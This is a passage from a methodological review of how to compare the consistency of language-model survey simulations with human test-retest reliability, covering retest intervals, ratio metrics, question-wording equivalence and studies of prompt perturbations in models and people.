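Hout and Hastings applied the method to the General Social Survey, whose panel members answered in 2006, 2008 and 2010. Of 265 core questions, 80 had a reliability above 0.85 and another 84 were between 0.70 and 0.85. A later version, *Reliability of the core items in the General Social Survey* (2016), added panels up to 2014 and found lower reliability. Only 62 of 293 questions were above 0.85, and 71 were between 0.70 and 0.85. The other 55% were below 0.70, although the paper's abstract describes most of the questions as scoring well.

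Many of the most reliable questions ask for facts about religion or family background, so they are a poor baseline for opinions. Most of the 15 least reliable questions, those below 0.40, concern racial and gender discrimination or racial stereotypes. The many researchers who test models on racial attitudes would therefore need to know that people are unusually inconsistent on this subject. The method can also count real change as unreliability. Questions about unemployment and hours worked were less reliable than other questions about work, which the article attributes to real changes in people's jobs during the recession.

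### How the same people can look more or less stable

**Topic and time.** Antoun and Cernat cite an analysis of the General Social Survey by the sociologist Duane Alwin, in which factual questions had an average reliability of 0.85 and non-factual ones 0.66 to 0.68. Real change in opinion also adds to the difference between studies, though usually slowly. *Measuring change and stability in personal culture using panel data* reports that over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972, and that three decades later so few did that the survey dropped the question. Even if support had fallen to zero, the average drop would have been about 0.05 percentage points every two weeks. This is only the net change, and more people may have changed their minds in any two weeks. But it suggests that two weeks is short enough to keep real change small on most subjects, unless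 an election or a war falls in between.

**Memory.** If the interval between interviews is short, people may repeat the answers they remember, which raises the correlation between the two sets of answers. Suppose a question has a reliability of 0.65, and people's true positions at the two interviews correlate at 0.90. Without memory, their answers would correlate at 0.65 × 0.90, or 0.585. If 20% of people repeat their remembered answer, and they are otherwise no different from the rest, the correlation rises to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.585, or about 0.67. This is close to the true reliability only because the effect of memory nearly cancels the effect of real changes in opinion. Asking people afterwards whether they remembered their answers would give some idea of the size of the memory effect. When both versions of the question have to fit into one session, putting many other questions between them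 would also help.

**Answer options.** A model that answers on three options can't be compared with people who answered on seven unless the researcher first merges the human answers into the same three groups, because the number of options affects how often a person's answers differ. Suppose a woman mildly favours a policy. On a seven-point scale she chooses 5 on 30% of occasions, 6 on 40% and 7 on 30%, so her retest disagreement, the chance that two of her answers differ, is 66%. If the survey offers only "oppose", "neutral" and "favour", she says "favour" every time and her retest disagreement is 0%.

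The scale also explains part of the gap between old and new findings. The ten-day data in *Latent-Predisposition Personas* come from people who rated 14 political statements on seven-point scales. Only 8.1% of their answer pairs fell on opposite sides of the midpoint, compared with roughly 35% on Converse's typical issue. The newer respondents could move to or from the middle option without counting as switchers. They also answered again after ten days instead of two years, were asked about different issues, and were volunteers from a paid-task website. Given these differences, the two figures don't justify concluding that Americans' opinions have become four times as stable.

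A baseline drawn from students or online workers may be wrong for the general public, even over the same interval, because some groups answer more consistently than others. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had 1,052 Americans answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart. The questions had 3.7 options on average, and people repeated their earlier answer 81.25% of the time. In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues report that this consistency differed by 5.2 percentage points between the most and least consistent political groups, 3.5 points between education groups and 3.9 points between income groups.

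The next table shows how much these choices can affect the comparison. It assumes a group of people whose answers to a single question have a reliability of 0.67, in line with Alwin's average, and whose true positions correlate at 0.95 from one year to the next. In the ten-day study, 15% of people repeat an answer they remember, and true positions hardly change. The model answers in the role of many different personas, and its repeated answers correlate at 0.65.

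| Human baseline | Human figure | Model's 0.65 divided by it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single question, ten days apart | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Single question, reliability from three interviews | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Single question, two years apart | 0.60 | 1.07 |
| Single question, four years apart | 0.55 | 1.19 |
| Average of ten questions, without memory or change | 0.95 | 0.68 |

The people and the model are the same in every row. A researcher could make the model look steadier than people just by choosing a panel with a long interval, and could still truthfully describe that panel as a respected national survey.

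### What two weeks would mean for a model

If the provider changes nothing, a model's answers in a new conversation two weeks from now come from the same probabilities as its answers today. Repeating a question therefore measures only noise, so the closest human counterpart to this measurement is the reliability estimated from three interviews.

When a study asks a model twice within one conversation, the first answer is part of the input for the second, which gives the model something like perfect recall. A study might do this to mimic people who answer both versions of a question in one sitting, but it should not mix these repeats with those from separate conversations.

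A model update is the closest thing a language model has to a change of opinion. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) observed one by accident in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*. They told ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo to answer as respondents from an American election survey and to rate groups such as Muslims, Christians and the two main parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They ran the same prompt in April, June and July 2023, and OpenAI updated the model on 25 June.

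Bisbee and colleagues then fitted a line predicting the later scores from those in April. A slope of 1 through the origin would mean that the scores agreed on average. In June the slope was 0.93. Noise alone pulls a slope below 1, because an extreme score is partly luck and the next one tends to be less extreme. The June result was statistically indistinguishable from what they got by comparing random samples of the April data. In July, after the update, the slope was 0.75, and the line predicted a score of about 19 for a group that had scored 0 in April. Comparing the two runs, like interviewing people a third time, shows roughly how much movement to expect without a change in the respondent.

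That model is no longer available, and OpenAI promised access to the original version only until September 2023, so nobody can repeat the April run. Newer models have the same problem in principle. Park and colleagues reran their simulations on Claude Opus 5.5 for the 2026 revision and warn that its behaviour may change between versions. Simulated people given the interview transcripts matched the real participants' answers 69.4% of the time, against 68.85% in the original study with an older model. These similar totals don't show that the two models gave similar answers, because two models that are each right about 69% of the time could disagree with each other on as many as 62% of answers.

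A model update also differs from ordinary opinion change because it affects every persona at once. If it makes the model more reluctant to express hostility, all the personas will give warmer answers. People in a panel mostly change their opinions for their own reasons and in different directions, although a shared event can move many of them the same way.

Researchers can separate lasting change from noise more easily in language models than in people, because they can repeat the same questions within one version of a model and across versions. If answers differ 10% of the time within a version and 25% of the time between versions, the update accounts for the additional 15 percentage points. A study comparing a model's noise with human noise should use the 10% figure. The 25% figure is more useful to someone who wants to know whether a chatbot will give the same advice after the next release.

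### Dividing by people's own consistency

Many studies summarise the comparison in a single ratio, with the model's figure on top and the human retest figure underneath. Park and colleagues made this popular. Their participants first gave a two-hour interview about their lives and views. For each participant, the researchers put the whole transcript into a prompt, told a language model to imitate that person, and asked it the survey questions. The model matched the real answers 68.85% of the time, and the participants matched their own answers 81.25% of the time two weeks later:

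0.6885 / 0.8125 = 0.85

The study's abstract describes the simulations as 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. This ratio measures accuracy rather than stability. To compare stability, a researcher would ask each simulated person the same questions twice and divide the rate of repeated answers by the human rate. If the simulations repeated 95% of their answers, the ratio would be 0.95 / 0.8125, or 1.17.

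The design is strong because its baseline comes from the same people and questions as the simulation, which few studies can offer. One possible flaw is that people gave their first answers after a two-hour interview. If Zaller and Feldman are right, the interview could have brought to mind considerations that had faded two weeks later, which would lower the human baseline.

A low human figure raises the model's score in any such ratio. If Park and colleagues' participants had repeated only 75% of their answers, the same simulations would have scored 0.92. If they had repeated 68.85%, the score would have been a perfect 1, without the simulations improving on a single question. A vaguer questionnaire or a longer wait before the retest could easily cause such a drop in human consistency.

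The scale also doesn't start at 0, because random guessing would match about 27% of the answers, for a ratio of 0.33. One remedy is to subtract the 27% from both figures before dividing, which lowers the 0.85 to 0.77.

A simulation can also score above 1. If a man says "yes" to a question 90% of the time, two of his own answers match 82% of the time. A simulation that always says "yes" matches him 90% of the time, for a ratio of 1.10, because only one of the two answers being compared varies randomly. For the same reason, an accuracy correlation should be divided by the square roots of both the human retest correlation and the simulation's own retest correlation. In the 2026 revision, Park and colleagues used this correction for scores on a personality questionnaire. For the simulations based on interviews, it raised the correlation between simulated and real scores from 0.83 to 0.85. Dividing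 instead by the human retest correlation itself, 0.95, would have given 0.87.

The difference is small because the human figure is high. If the human retest correlation were 0.40, as on many of Converse's issues, a simulation that correlated with people at 0.50 would score 1.25 when divided by the retest correlation and 0.79 when divided by its square root. No square root is needed when a study compares a model's stability with people's stability, because both figures are retest correlations.

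Calculating a separate ratio for each person creates another problem. Some of Park and colleagues' participants made exactly the same choices in both sessions, so their average error was 0 and the researchers could not divide by it. People whose error is close to 0 can have very large ratios that distort the average. Dividing one group average by the other avoids this, and reporting both averages alongside the ratio lets readers make their own comparison.

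*Latent-Predisposition Personas* applies the ratio to stability by dividing the reliability of simulated American survey respondents' answers by the human retest correlation on the same questions. Researchers often try to make simulated publics more varied by raising the temperature, asking for diverse views or adding life stories. On the model Qwen3.8-27B, such methods left reliability at 33% to 59% of the human level over ten days. The simulated respondents crossed the midpoint of the scale between two answers in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, about twice the human rate of 8.1%.

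The study's own method gives each persona lasting traits, such as how closely the person follows politics and where they depart from their party's views. It then sharpens the model's probabilities, so that a 60–40 split between two options becomes about 94–6. With this method, Qwen's reliability was 0.95 times the human level, and 7.4% of its pairs of answers crossed the midpoint. But the researchers chose the amount of sharpening partly to bring reliability close to the human level in half of the ten-day data. The 0.95 therefore shows that the method can be tuned to approach human reliability and that the result carries over to the other half of the data, but it isn't evidence that Qwen is naturally as stable as people.

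With the same settings, a second model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, reached a ratio of 1.24, and only 0.4% of its pairs crossed the midpoint. GPT-6.1-Sol reached 1.38 with ordinary demographic personas, before any adjustment to match the public's answers. A ratio above 1 could mean that these models are less noisy than people, but people changing their minds within the ten days would also raise it. The highest possible ratio also depends on the human baseline. A perfectly reliable model scores 1.43 if people's answers correlate at 0.70, and 2 if they correlate at 0.50.

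Some of the study's human figures match the simulated people more closely than others. The ten-day figure comes from the same survey as the simulation. For the General Social Survey, the simulated people represent respondents from 2024, but the human retest figure comes from people interviewed in 2006 and again in 2008. In the ten-day test, Qwen's ratio fell from 0.95 to 0.83 when the model was given reworded questions. People had answered the same wording twice, so it's unclear whether rewording would have made their answers less stable to the same degree.

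The two-year interval matters most for the study's threshold, which is a ratio of at least 0.9 for human-level stability. On the General Social Survey, Qwen with lasting traits scored exactly 0.90. The human correlation in the ratio's denominator is the product of reliability and the stability of true positions. If true positions correlated at 0.90 over the two years, removing real change would raise the human correlation by a factor of 1/0.90 and lower the ratio to 0.81, below the threshold. Researchers who want to simulate two interviews two years apart should keep real change in the baseline, but those who want to know whether a model's answers are noisier than a person's should remove it or use a panel with an interval short enough that little real change occurs.

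## Deciding which changes to a question keep its meaning

A researcher who repeats a question in identical words is clearly asking the same question twice. If anything about the question changes and the answer changes too, either the respondent is unstable or the two versions differ in meaning. Researchers who call their variants meaning-preserving therefore have to state what makes two versions the same question.

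Researchers use at least four criteria to decide whether two versions of a question have the same meaning. They may require that the versions have the same truth conditions, that judges rate them as equivalent, that random halves of a human sample answer them alike, or that another researcher might realistically have written either one. Two versions can easily meet one of these criteria and fail another.

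### Versions that are logically equivalent

Two statements have the same truth conditions if no situation makes one true and the other false. For opinion questions, the test is whether an answer to one version commits a person to a particular answer to the other. Even when two versions pass this test, people can answer them very differently.

In 1941, Donald Rugg published a split-ballot experiment on free speech. Half of his American sample got the question "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half got the same question with "forbid" instead of "allow". A country that doesn't allow something forbids it, so everyone who says "no" to the first question should say "yes" to the second. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports that 62% of Rugg's respondents were against allowing the speeches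 but only 46% were for forbidding them. Frankovic's CBS News article *Forbid Or Allow?* gives 75% and 54%, probably because it leaves out people without an opinion. On her figures, at least 21% of people would have contradicted themselves if Rugg had asked them both questions.

Klein and colleagues repeated Rugg's experiment with 6,344 participants in 36 samples, and the effect was among the largest of the 13 they tested. Rugg, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, thought that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more obvious. Frankovic adds that "allow" may suggest approval. In *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, Holleman (1999) ran two experiments, on environmental issues and on ethnic groups, and concluded that the "forbid" and "allow" questions measure the same attitude but that people translate it into answers differently. According to the leading hypothesis,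 people with moderate views find both "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" too extreme. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006) tested this hypothesis in ten experiments and found that it explains only part of the effect. The answers to "allow" questions also have less definite meanings.

A simple version of the hypothesis reproduces Rugg's percentages. It ranks people from those most eager to stop the speeches to those most eager to permit them. The first 54% say "yes" to forbidding the speeches, and the last 25% say "yes" to allowing them. The 21% in between find both words too strong and say "no" to both questions. Their views are steady and their answers contain no noise, but a researcher who treats "forbid" and "not allow" as equivalent would count all of them as inconsistent.

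The effect of replacing "not allow" with "forbid" also depends on the subject. Frankovic reports two experiments in the 1989 General Social Survey. In one, 32% of respondents would not allow marriages between black and white people, but only 19% would forbid them. In the other, 35% would not allow a speech by an admitted communist, and 34% would forbid it. A researcher therefore can't approve a pair of words for one question and assume it works for every other.

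Variants may fail the logical criterion even when a researcher adopts it. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had a language model replace words with synonyms in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and told it to keep technical terms. It still changed "Hierarchy of needs", the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, to "Ladder of necessities". Across 23 models, accuracy fell by 7.72 percentage points with synonyms and by 1.64 points when only the sentence structure changed. Faulty rewording may explain some of the larger drop, since a student who had learned Maslow's term could also miss the reworded answer.

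### Asking judges

Human judges can catch mistakes of this kind, but they tend to miss others. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, used GPT-4o-mini to write 200 opinion questions and five paraphrases of each. One of the two researchers checked the paraphrases, and about 7% needed small corrections. With only one judge, they could not measure agreement between judges.

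Their sample question asks whether higher education should be free for students. One paraphrase asks whether free university would be fair, another whether students should have a right to it, and a third whether governments should eliminate tuition fees. A person might think free university is fair but unaffordable, and so answer "yes" to one version and "no" to another without contradiction.

The steadiest model in the study, DeepSeek Reasoner, gave its majority answer about 91% of the time. With five paraphrases per question, that is an average of 0.45 deviating answers per question. If a little under half of the questions had one paraphrase with a different meaning, the model could have produced all the deviations by responding to those differences.

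A study can set a stricter test by asking judges whether a sensible person could say "yes" to one version of a question and "no" to the other, rather than whether the two versions mean the same. It should use several judges, hide the models' answers from them, and report how often the judges agree with each other. Most judges would probably still accept "forbid" and "not allow" as equivalent, as people generally do, because judges are better at spotting a change of subject than a change of tone.

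### Letting people's answers decide

A split-ballot experiment can detect changes of tone. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran many of them, and their archive, *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980* (2006), covers more than 200 experiments in 34 surveys. In 1974 they asked some Americans whether someone who opposes all churches and religion should be "allowed to speak", and others whether that person should be "allowed the freedom to speak". Support was 65.8% with the first wording and 71.7% with the second.

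In *Lack of replication or generalization?*, Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022) repeated this experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries. The extra words raised support in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in Britain, France or the four Nordic countries in the study. Silber and colleagues attribute the difference to how much people in each country value freedom. By this criterion, the two versions have the same meaning in Denmark but not in Canada. A study of personas can use the result for each persona's country, but a model without a persona has no corresponding country.

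The sample also has to be large enough. With 500 people in each half, an effect of 5.9 points would reach statistical significance only about half the time. The rest of the time, the researcher would declare the versions equivalent. Two versions can also produce the same overall percentages while particular groups answer them differently. Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, found that a change of tone may alter how answers correlate with education. If a new word makes graduates more likely to choose an answer and everyone else less likely, the total might not change.

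The more serious problem is circularity. If a study keeps only the variants that don't change people's answers, people will look stable because the researcher has removed every variant that changed their answers.

Suppose a team writes 100 rewordings of a question. Forty of them shift the share of people saying "yes" by 12 points, and the other 60 shift it by 1 point. Forty also shift the model's share by 12 points and 60 shift it by 1 point, but which rewordings have a large effect on the model is unrelated to which have a large effect on people, so only 16 shift both shares by 12 points.

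| Rewordings the team keeps | Average shift in people | Average shift in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 | 5.4 points | 5.4 points |
| The 60 that barely move people | 1.0 point | 5.4 points |
| The 40 that move the model | 5.4 points | 12.0 points |

People and the model are equally stable, but either way of selecting the rewordings makes the model look much less stable than people. The filter uses only net change, so many people may still change their answers on the 60 rewordings in ways that cancel out.

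Choosing changes to a question by how people answer is legitimate for testing the argument that models lack opinions, because that argument depends on changes that shift models' answers but barely affect people's. If the team measures people's shift again in a new sample, it could report that the model shifts by 5.4 points where people shift by 1, but not that people are steadier in general.

Selecting changes that move models is harder to notice. Kamal and colleagues chose their types of change partly because each tests a known source of instability, and much of the research they drew on tested models. That makes sense for finding a model's weaknesses, but using the same changes to compare models with people is like testing human stability with only "forbid" and "freedom" questions. Frankovic notes that differences as large as Rugg's are the exception, so a test built from famous wording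 experiments would make people look less stable than they usually are.

### What another researcher might have written

Researchers can avoid both kinds of selection by taking their variants from ordinary survey practice. They might collect the wordings that several polling organisations use for one subject, or give the same brief to several question writers who work separately. The results show how much a published finding would have changed if somebody else had written the questionnaire.

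This criterion excludes variants that nobody would use in a survey, such as those in which Kamal and colleagues replaced some option letters with rare Unicode symbols. It includes both "forbid" and "allow", because pollsters have used both. But it doesn't guarantee that a variant keeps the question's meaning, since a pollster might well ask whether free university is fair. To support a claim about opinions, the study therefore also needs judges.

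### The kinds of variant

The table gives a rough guide to the common kinds of changes. The last column is a judgement about ordinary survey respondents, which a study can check by asking some of them.

| Variant | What a changed answer may mean | Would people notice the change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase | The phrasing matters, or the new sentence asks something else | Yes, if they see both versions |
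| Synonym | The two words differ in tone or strength | Sometimes |
| Negation or reversed statement | The respondent tends to agree, or overlooked "not" | Usually |
| Typing errors | The respondent misread the question | Often, but they can usually read past it |
| Layout | Spacing, capitals or punctuation matter | Rarely |
| Option order | The respondent favours a position in the list | Rarely, unless the order is odd |
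| Option labels | The letter or number matters apart from the option | Rarely |
| Scale length | The old and new options don't correspond | Yes |
| Translation | The languages carry different associations, or the translation is inexact | Only if they know both languages |

Paraphrases can also help detect answers a model has memorised. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) rephrased questionnaire items because models had probably seen the originals in training and might have learned a pattern of answers. If a model answers the original items consistently but not the paraphrases, it may only have memorised the questionnaire.

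Reversed statements need care because some people agree with almost anything. They will agree both that immigration helps the economy and that it harms it. Somebody who thinks immigration makes no difference can disagree with both statements without contradicting themselves. "Immigration does not help the economy" is closer to the logical opposite of the first statement, but people can easily miss the "not".

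When survey researchers vary the order of options on a rating scale, they normally reverse the scale rather than scramble it. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) includes a question whose options run from "major problem" through "minor problem" to "not a problem", and a variant that reverses them. "Minor problem" is in the middle both times, so a model that always picks the second option would look perfectly stable. Scrambling the options would reveal this pattern, but it would also produce a scale that respondents don't normally see. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), models' answers varied greatly with the direction of the options and the required response format.

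Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, focused on the answer scale. They took 1,235 questions from OpinionQA, a collection of American poll questions, and gave each one five reworded scales and six option orders, with four ways of labelling the options. They tested eight open-weight models, both as base models and after training to follow instructions. The base models tended to pick early options, changed their answers when the labels changed, and sometimes switched to the opposite side of an issue. Instruction training cut the variance of the answers by about half.

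When the options were in random order, the instruction-trained models were more consistent if the options had no labels. Kandlinger and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the label and the option it stands for. Part of the instability therefore came from letter labels, which somebody answering by telephone might never encounter. Their versions of a question also differ in the number of options, and it is harder to argue that this change keeps the meaning. A four-point scale without a middle option forces an undecided person to take a side, and adding a middle option removes that pressure.

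Scale length affects noise in models as well as in people. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) gave 19 model configurations the same healthcare cases repeatedly. The median share of trials with the most common answer ranged across questions from 68% to 84% on five-point scales and from 63% to 73% on seven-point scales. The questions also differed between the scales, but the paper attributes part of the gap to the larger number of options. A researcher who varies scale length should therefore measure retest disagreement on each scale and decide in advance which options count as the same answer.

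Translating a question changes both its words and its language. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a political questionnaire, in English, Spanish and French. In four or five of the ten pairs of models, the two models swapped places when the language changed, though some of those pairs had been close. New translations gave the same broad pattern, but some individual shifts changed size or even direction. The paper also cites a study of voting-advice questions in five European languages that found very few differences. To compare such results with people, a researcher would need bilingual respondents, who may not be typical of the wider public in either language.

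### How the mix decides the result

Most studies average over several kinds of variant, so the result depends on how much weight each kind gets. Kamal and colleagues measured consistency on opinion questions as the average share of variants that produced the most common answer, and their full set of scores shows how large this effect can be.

| What changed | Average consistency |
| --- | --- |
| Option order | 0.328 |
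| Layout | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase of the instruction | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.928 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.933 |

The models' mean score across the seven kinds of variant is 0.787. It is about 0.92 for just the paraphrases, logical equivalents and synonyms, and 0.61 for the three presentation changes. If people scored 0.85 on every kind of variant, the models would be less stable than people on the full set, more stable on the rewordings, and far less stable on the presentation changes. Dropping only option order would raise the models' mean to 0.86, almost exactly the assumed human score.

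Kamal and colleagues recommend reporting changes of meaning and changes of surface separately, which avoids the problem of weights. The 0.92 still has a narrower meaning than it seems to, because their paraphrases and logical equivalents changed only the instruction that tells the model how to answer. Rugg changed the opinion question itself, so we can't use his results to predict how people would score on these variants.

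### Whether anyone translated the letters back

The figure for option order needs checking before anyone relies on it. Shuffling the options can change which answer the letter A stands for, so the researcher has to translate each letter back into its option. Kamal and colleagues say they did this when they replaced the labels. For shuffled options, they mention only tracking the correct answer where one exists, which doesn't cover opinion questions.

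A question with four options can be shown in four orders, so that each option appears once in each position. If the researcher converts the answer letters back to the options they stand for, a model that always chooses "agree" scores 1 and a model that always chooses the first option scores 0.25. Without this conversion, the two scores are reversed, and a model with a perfectly stable opinion gets the lowest possible score.

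The reported 0.328 is lower than chance would usually produce. A model that picked randomly among four options would average 0.53 over four orders, because some answers would repeat by luck. Even over all 24 possible orders, it would average about 0.36. Such a low score suggests that something spread the answers evenly across the options. The models may have chosen options by their position, or the researchers may have counted the answer letters without converting them back to the options they stood for. This is only a hint, because questions with more than four options would lower the chance figure.

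The knowledge questions in the same study provide another. Their consistency under shuffled options was 0.485. If the letters had been translated, average accuracy could be no higher than that, because the correct answer can't be more common than the most common answer, so the models would have been right less than half the time. Kostić and colleagues found that Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were 57% to 66% accurate on MMLU, one of the three knowledge tests Kamal and colleagues used. Kamal and colleagues name the same four families but not the exact models, so theirs may have been weaker. Shuffling may also have lowered their accuracy.

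The paper may also contain a copying mistake elsewhere, because its table of prompt effects for each dataset has exactly the same figures as the Gemma rows in a fuller table. Until somebody rescores the raw answers, the 0.328 is weak evidence that option order affects models so strongly. The 0.743 for layout doesn't depend on translating shuffled options, so it is better evidence that models differ from people. Few people would change an opinion because a colon had become a dash, although no people took the test.

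### Fixing the set in advance

A study can prevent most of these problems by settling its variants before anyone answers them:

1. State the claim and the criterion in a sentence, for example "two versions are the same question if at least four of five judges say that no sensible person could answer them differently".
2. Have several people write the variants separately, without seeing how people or models answered earlier versions. Decide beforehand how many variants of each kind to include.
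3. Give the variants to judges from the population that the human sample represents. Publish their level of agreement and the variants they rejected.
4. Add a few pairs that are known to move people, such as "forbid" and "allow", and report them separately. If the human sample doesn't react to any of them, it may be too small or too inattentive to show stability on the rest.
5. Test the scoring on two artificial respondents, one that always chooses the same option and one that always chooses the same position. Only the first should get a perfect score when the options move.
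6. Publish the list, the weights and the scoring rules with a date before collecting answers. If a variant later turns out to be faulty, report the results with and without it, for people and models alike.

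## Experiments that gave people and models the same changes

Once a study has fixed its variants, both people and models have to answer them. Many comparisons use findings from earlier survey research instead of testing people. In most of those that did test people, the participants rated texts or played a game, so the results are hard to apply to opinions.

### Comparing models with published findings about people

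A team at Carnegie Mellon University released *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* in 2023 and published it in a journal the next year. They took questions from the American Trends Panel, a survey by the polling organisation Pew Research, and changed them in five ways that survey researchers had found to bias people:

- inviting agreement ("Wouldn't you agree that...?")
- asking about forbidding something instead of allowing it
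- reversing the options
- adding "don't know" to a scale that already had a middle option
- adding or removing the middle option

The researchers also added three kinds of typing error that they expected people to ignore: wrong letters, swapped letters, and words with all their inner letters scrambled. This gave them 2,578 pairs of questions. Nine models answered each version 50 times at temperature 1. Six were from Meta's Llama 2 family, one was a modified Llama 2 called Solar, and two were versions of GPT-3.5.

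For each bias, the team counted how many of the 50 answers moved in the direction that people's answers move, and averaged the counts over the questions. A human-like model would show a clear shift for all five biases and none for the typing errors. No model did, and typing errors shifted every model's answers significantly on some sets of questions. The largest Llama 2 without assistant training came closest to the human pattern, but typing errors still shifted its answers in three of the five sets. The assistant versions of Llama 2 reacted less than the base versions to the changes that bias people, and more to typing errors. Where typing errors had a significant effect on both versions, the effect was on average 68% larger in the assistant version.

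No people answered these questions, which the study lists as a limitation. It compares the models only with the direction of known human effects, not their size. Its evidence that typing errors don't matter to people comes from reading research showing that people can recognise words with scrambled letters. But someone who can decipher "sluhod be aewolld to piolt derons" might still answer less carefully, or think the survey is a joke.

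The human findings may not fit the new questions either. In the study's example of "allow" and "forbid", one version asks whether voting is a privilege that can be limited, and the other asks whether it is a fundamental right that should not be forbidden. These versions differ by far more than the single word Rugg changed in his experiment on free speech, so his result gives little reason to expect a particular shift.

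The scoring for option order also has a problem. The study describes people as favouring options at the top of a written list. But its published formula subtracts the number of times an option is chosen when listed first from the number of times it is chosen when listed last. A positive score, which the study treats as human-like, would then mean the model favoured the end of the list. Either the description or the formula may be a misprint.

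Averaging over questions can also hide instability, because opposite shifts on different questions cancel out. The results also depend on the number of questions, which was 271 for option order and 40 for "allow" and "forbid". If shifts vary equally from question to question in both sets, the smallest detectable average shift is about 2.6 times smaller in the larger set. A typing error could therefore have a statistically significant effect in one set and not in the other, even if it affected the model equally in both.

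### The same approach with newer models

In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, 62 questions from the World Values Survey. They used ten kinds of change, including paraphrases, synonyms, typing errors, a reversed scale and a plea not to refuse. Each model answered each version 25 times at its default temperature, which made 167,400 simulated interviews. No people answered the changed questions.

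Larger models gave more stable answers. Gemini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama often gave exactly the same distribution of answers as before the change on more than half of the questions, while the smallest Llama did so on fewer than 5% on average. Paraphrasing a question changed most models' answers more than replacing words with synonyms did. Combining a paraphrase with a reversed scale was the most disruptive change for all but one model.

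Requiring an identical distribution is a harsh test because it counts noise as sensitivity. If a model has a 90% chance of saying "agree" and a 10% chance of saying "disagree", whatever the wording, two sets of 25 answers from it will have the same split only about 19% of the time. This model would fail on about four questions out of five without reacting to any change, while a model that always said "agree" would pass every time. Rupprecht and colleagues found that smaller models gave more random answers to an unchanged question, so part of their apparent sensitivity must be noise. Asking each original question another 25 times would have shown how much.

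The clearest result was that all nine models favoured the last option. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option more than 20 times as often when reversing the scale moved it to the end. Rupprecht and colleagues had expected the opposite, because people who read a list tend to favour the top. People who hear a list tend to favour the end, so they liken the models to respondents in a spoken interview. The Carnegie Mellon team used written surveys as their standard, and by that standard the same behaviour is not humanlike. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by deciding whether to compare models with people who read the options or people who hear them before seeing the models' answers. The size of the effect matters as well as its direction, since moving an option is unlikely to make people choose it 20 times as often.

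### Raters and models with the same instructions

In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and models the same changes to instructions for labelling short texts. One such instruction was "How do you rate the offensiveness of this text?", followed by a list of labels. They expected "neutral" changes not to affect people's answers. These included synonyms, punctuation, capitals, typing errors and the order of the labels. They expected "sensitive" changes to affect people's answers. These included new sets of labels, added definitions, a request for a confidence score, and appeals such as "Be careful with your answer".

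Five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters labelled the texts at temperature 0.6, giving 100 valid answers for each text and instruction. The human part covered two tasks, rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion in it. For each task, Li and colleagues tested the original instruction and nine variants on about a tenth of the texts. Ten Americans from Prolific, a website for paid studies, labelled each text under each instruction. Nobody saw more than one version of the instruction for a task, so this was a split-ballot experiment, which can measure only net change.

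The researchers used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the labels under each variant with those under the original instruction. A divergence of 0 means the two distributions are identical. For five kinds of change, the table shows the divergence for people beside the average and range for the five models.

| Task and change | People | Models' average | Models' range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
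| Offensiveness: conjunction | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.03–0.10 |
| Offensiveness: reversed labels | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.18–0.48 |
| Offensiveness: typing error in a label | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.09–0.51 |
| Offensiveness: capitals in labels | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.11–0.45 |
| Offensiveness: finer or coarser labels | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.35–0.57 |
| Emotion: conjunction | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.02–0.04 |
| Emotion: shuffled labels | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.12–0.25 |
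| Emotion: typing error in a label | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.14–0.35 |
| Emotion: capitals in labels | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.04–0.20 |
| Emotion: synonyms as labels | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.35–0.48 |

Over all 18 comparisons, the average divergence was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.14. People's divergence was almost the same for every change, while the models' depended heavily on which change they got. Li and colleagues conclude from this that people are less sensitive to the instruction, and that small samples explain people's higher average, which makes them look less stable.

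The results for adding "or" before the last label support that reading. Such a small change is unlikely to have altered many people's judgement of a text, yet their divergence was 0.31 and 0.32. Nearly all of that must be noise from comparing one group of ten with another. If half the population would call a text offensive, the percentages who say so in two groups of ten typically differ by about 22 points by chance, compared with about 7 points in two groups of 100.

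If we treat the conjunction figures as a rough measure of noise, reversing the offensiveness labels adds 0.01 to people's divergence and 0.22 to the models' beyond that noise. A typing error in an emotion label adds 0.02 for people and 0.22 for models. These results fit the paper's claim that both changes affect people less than models.

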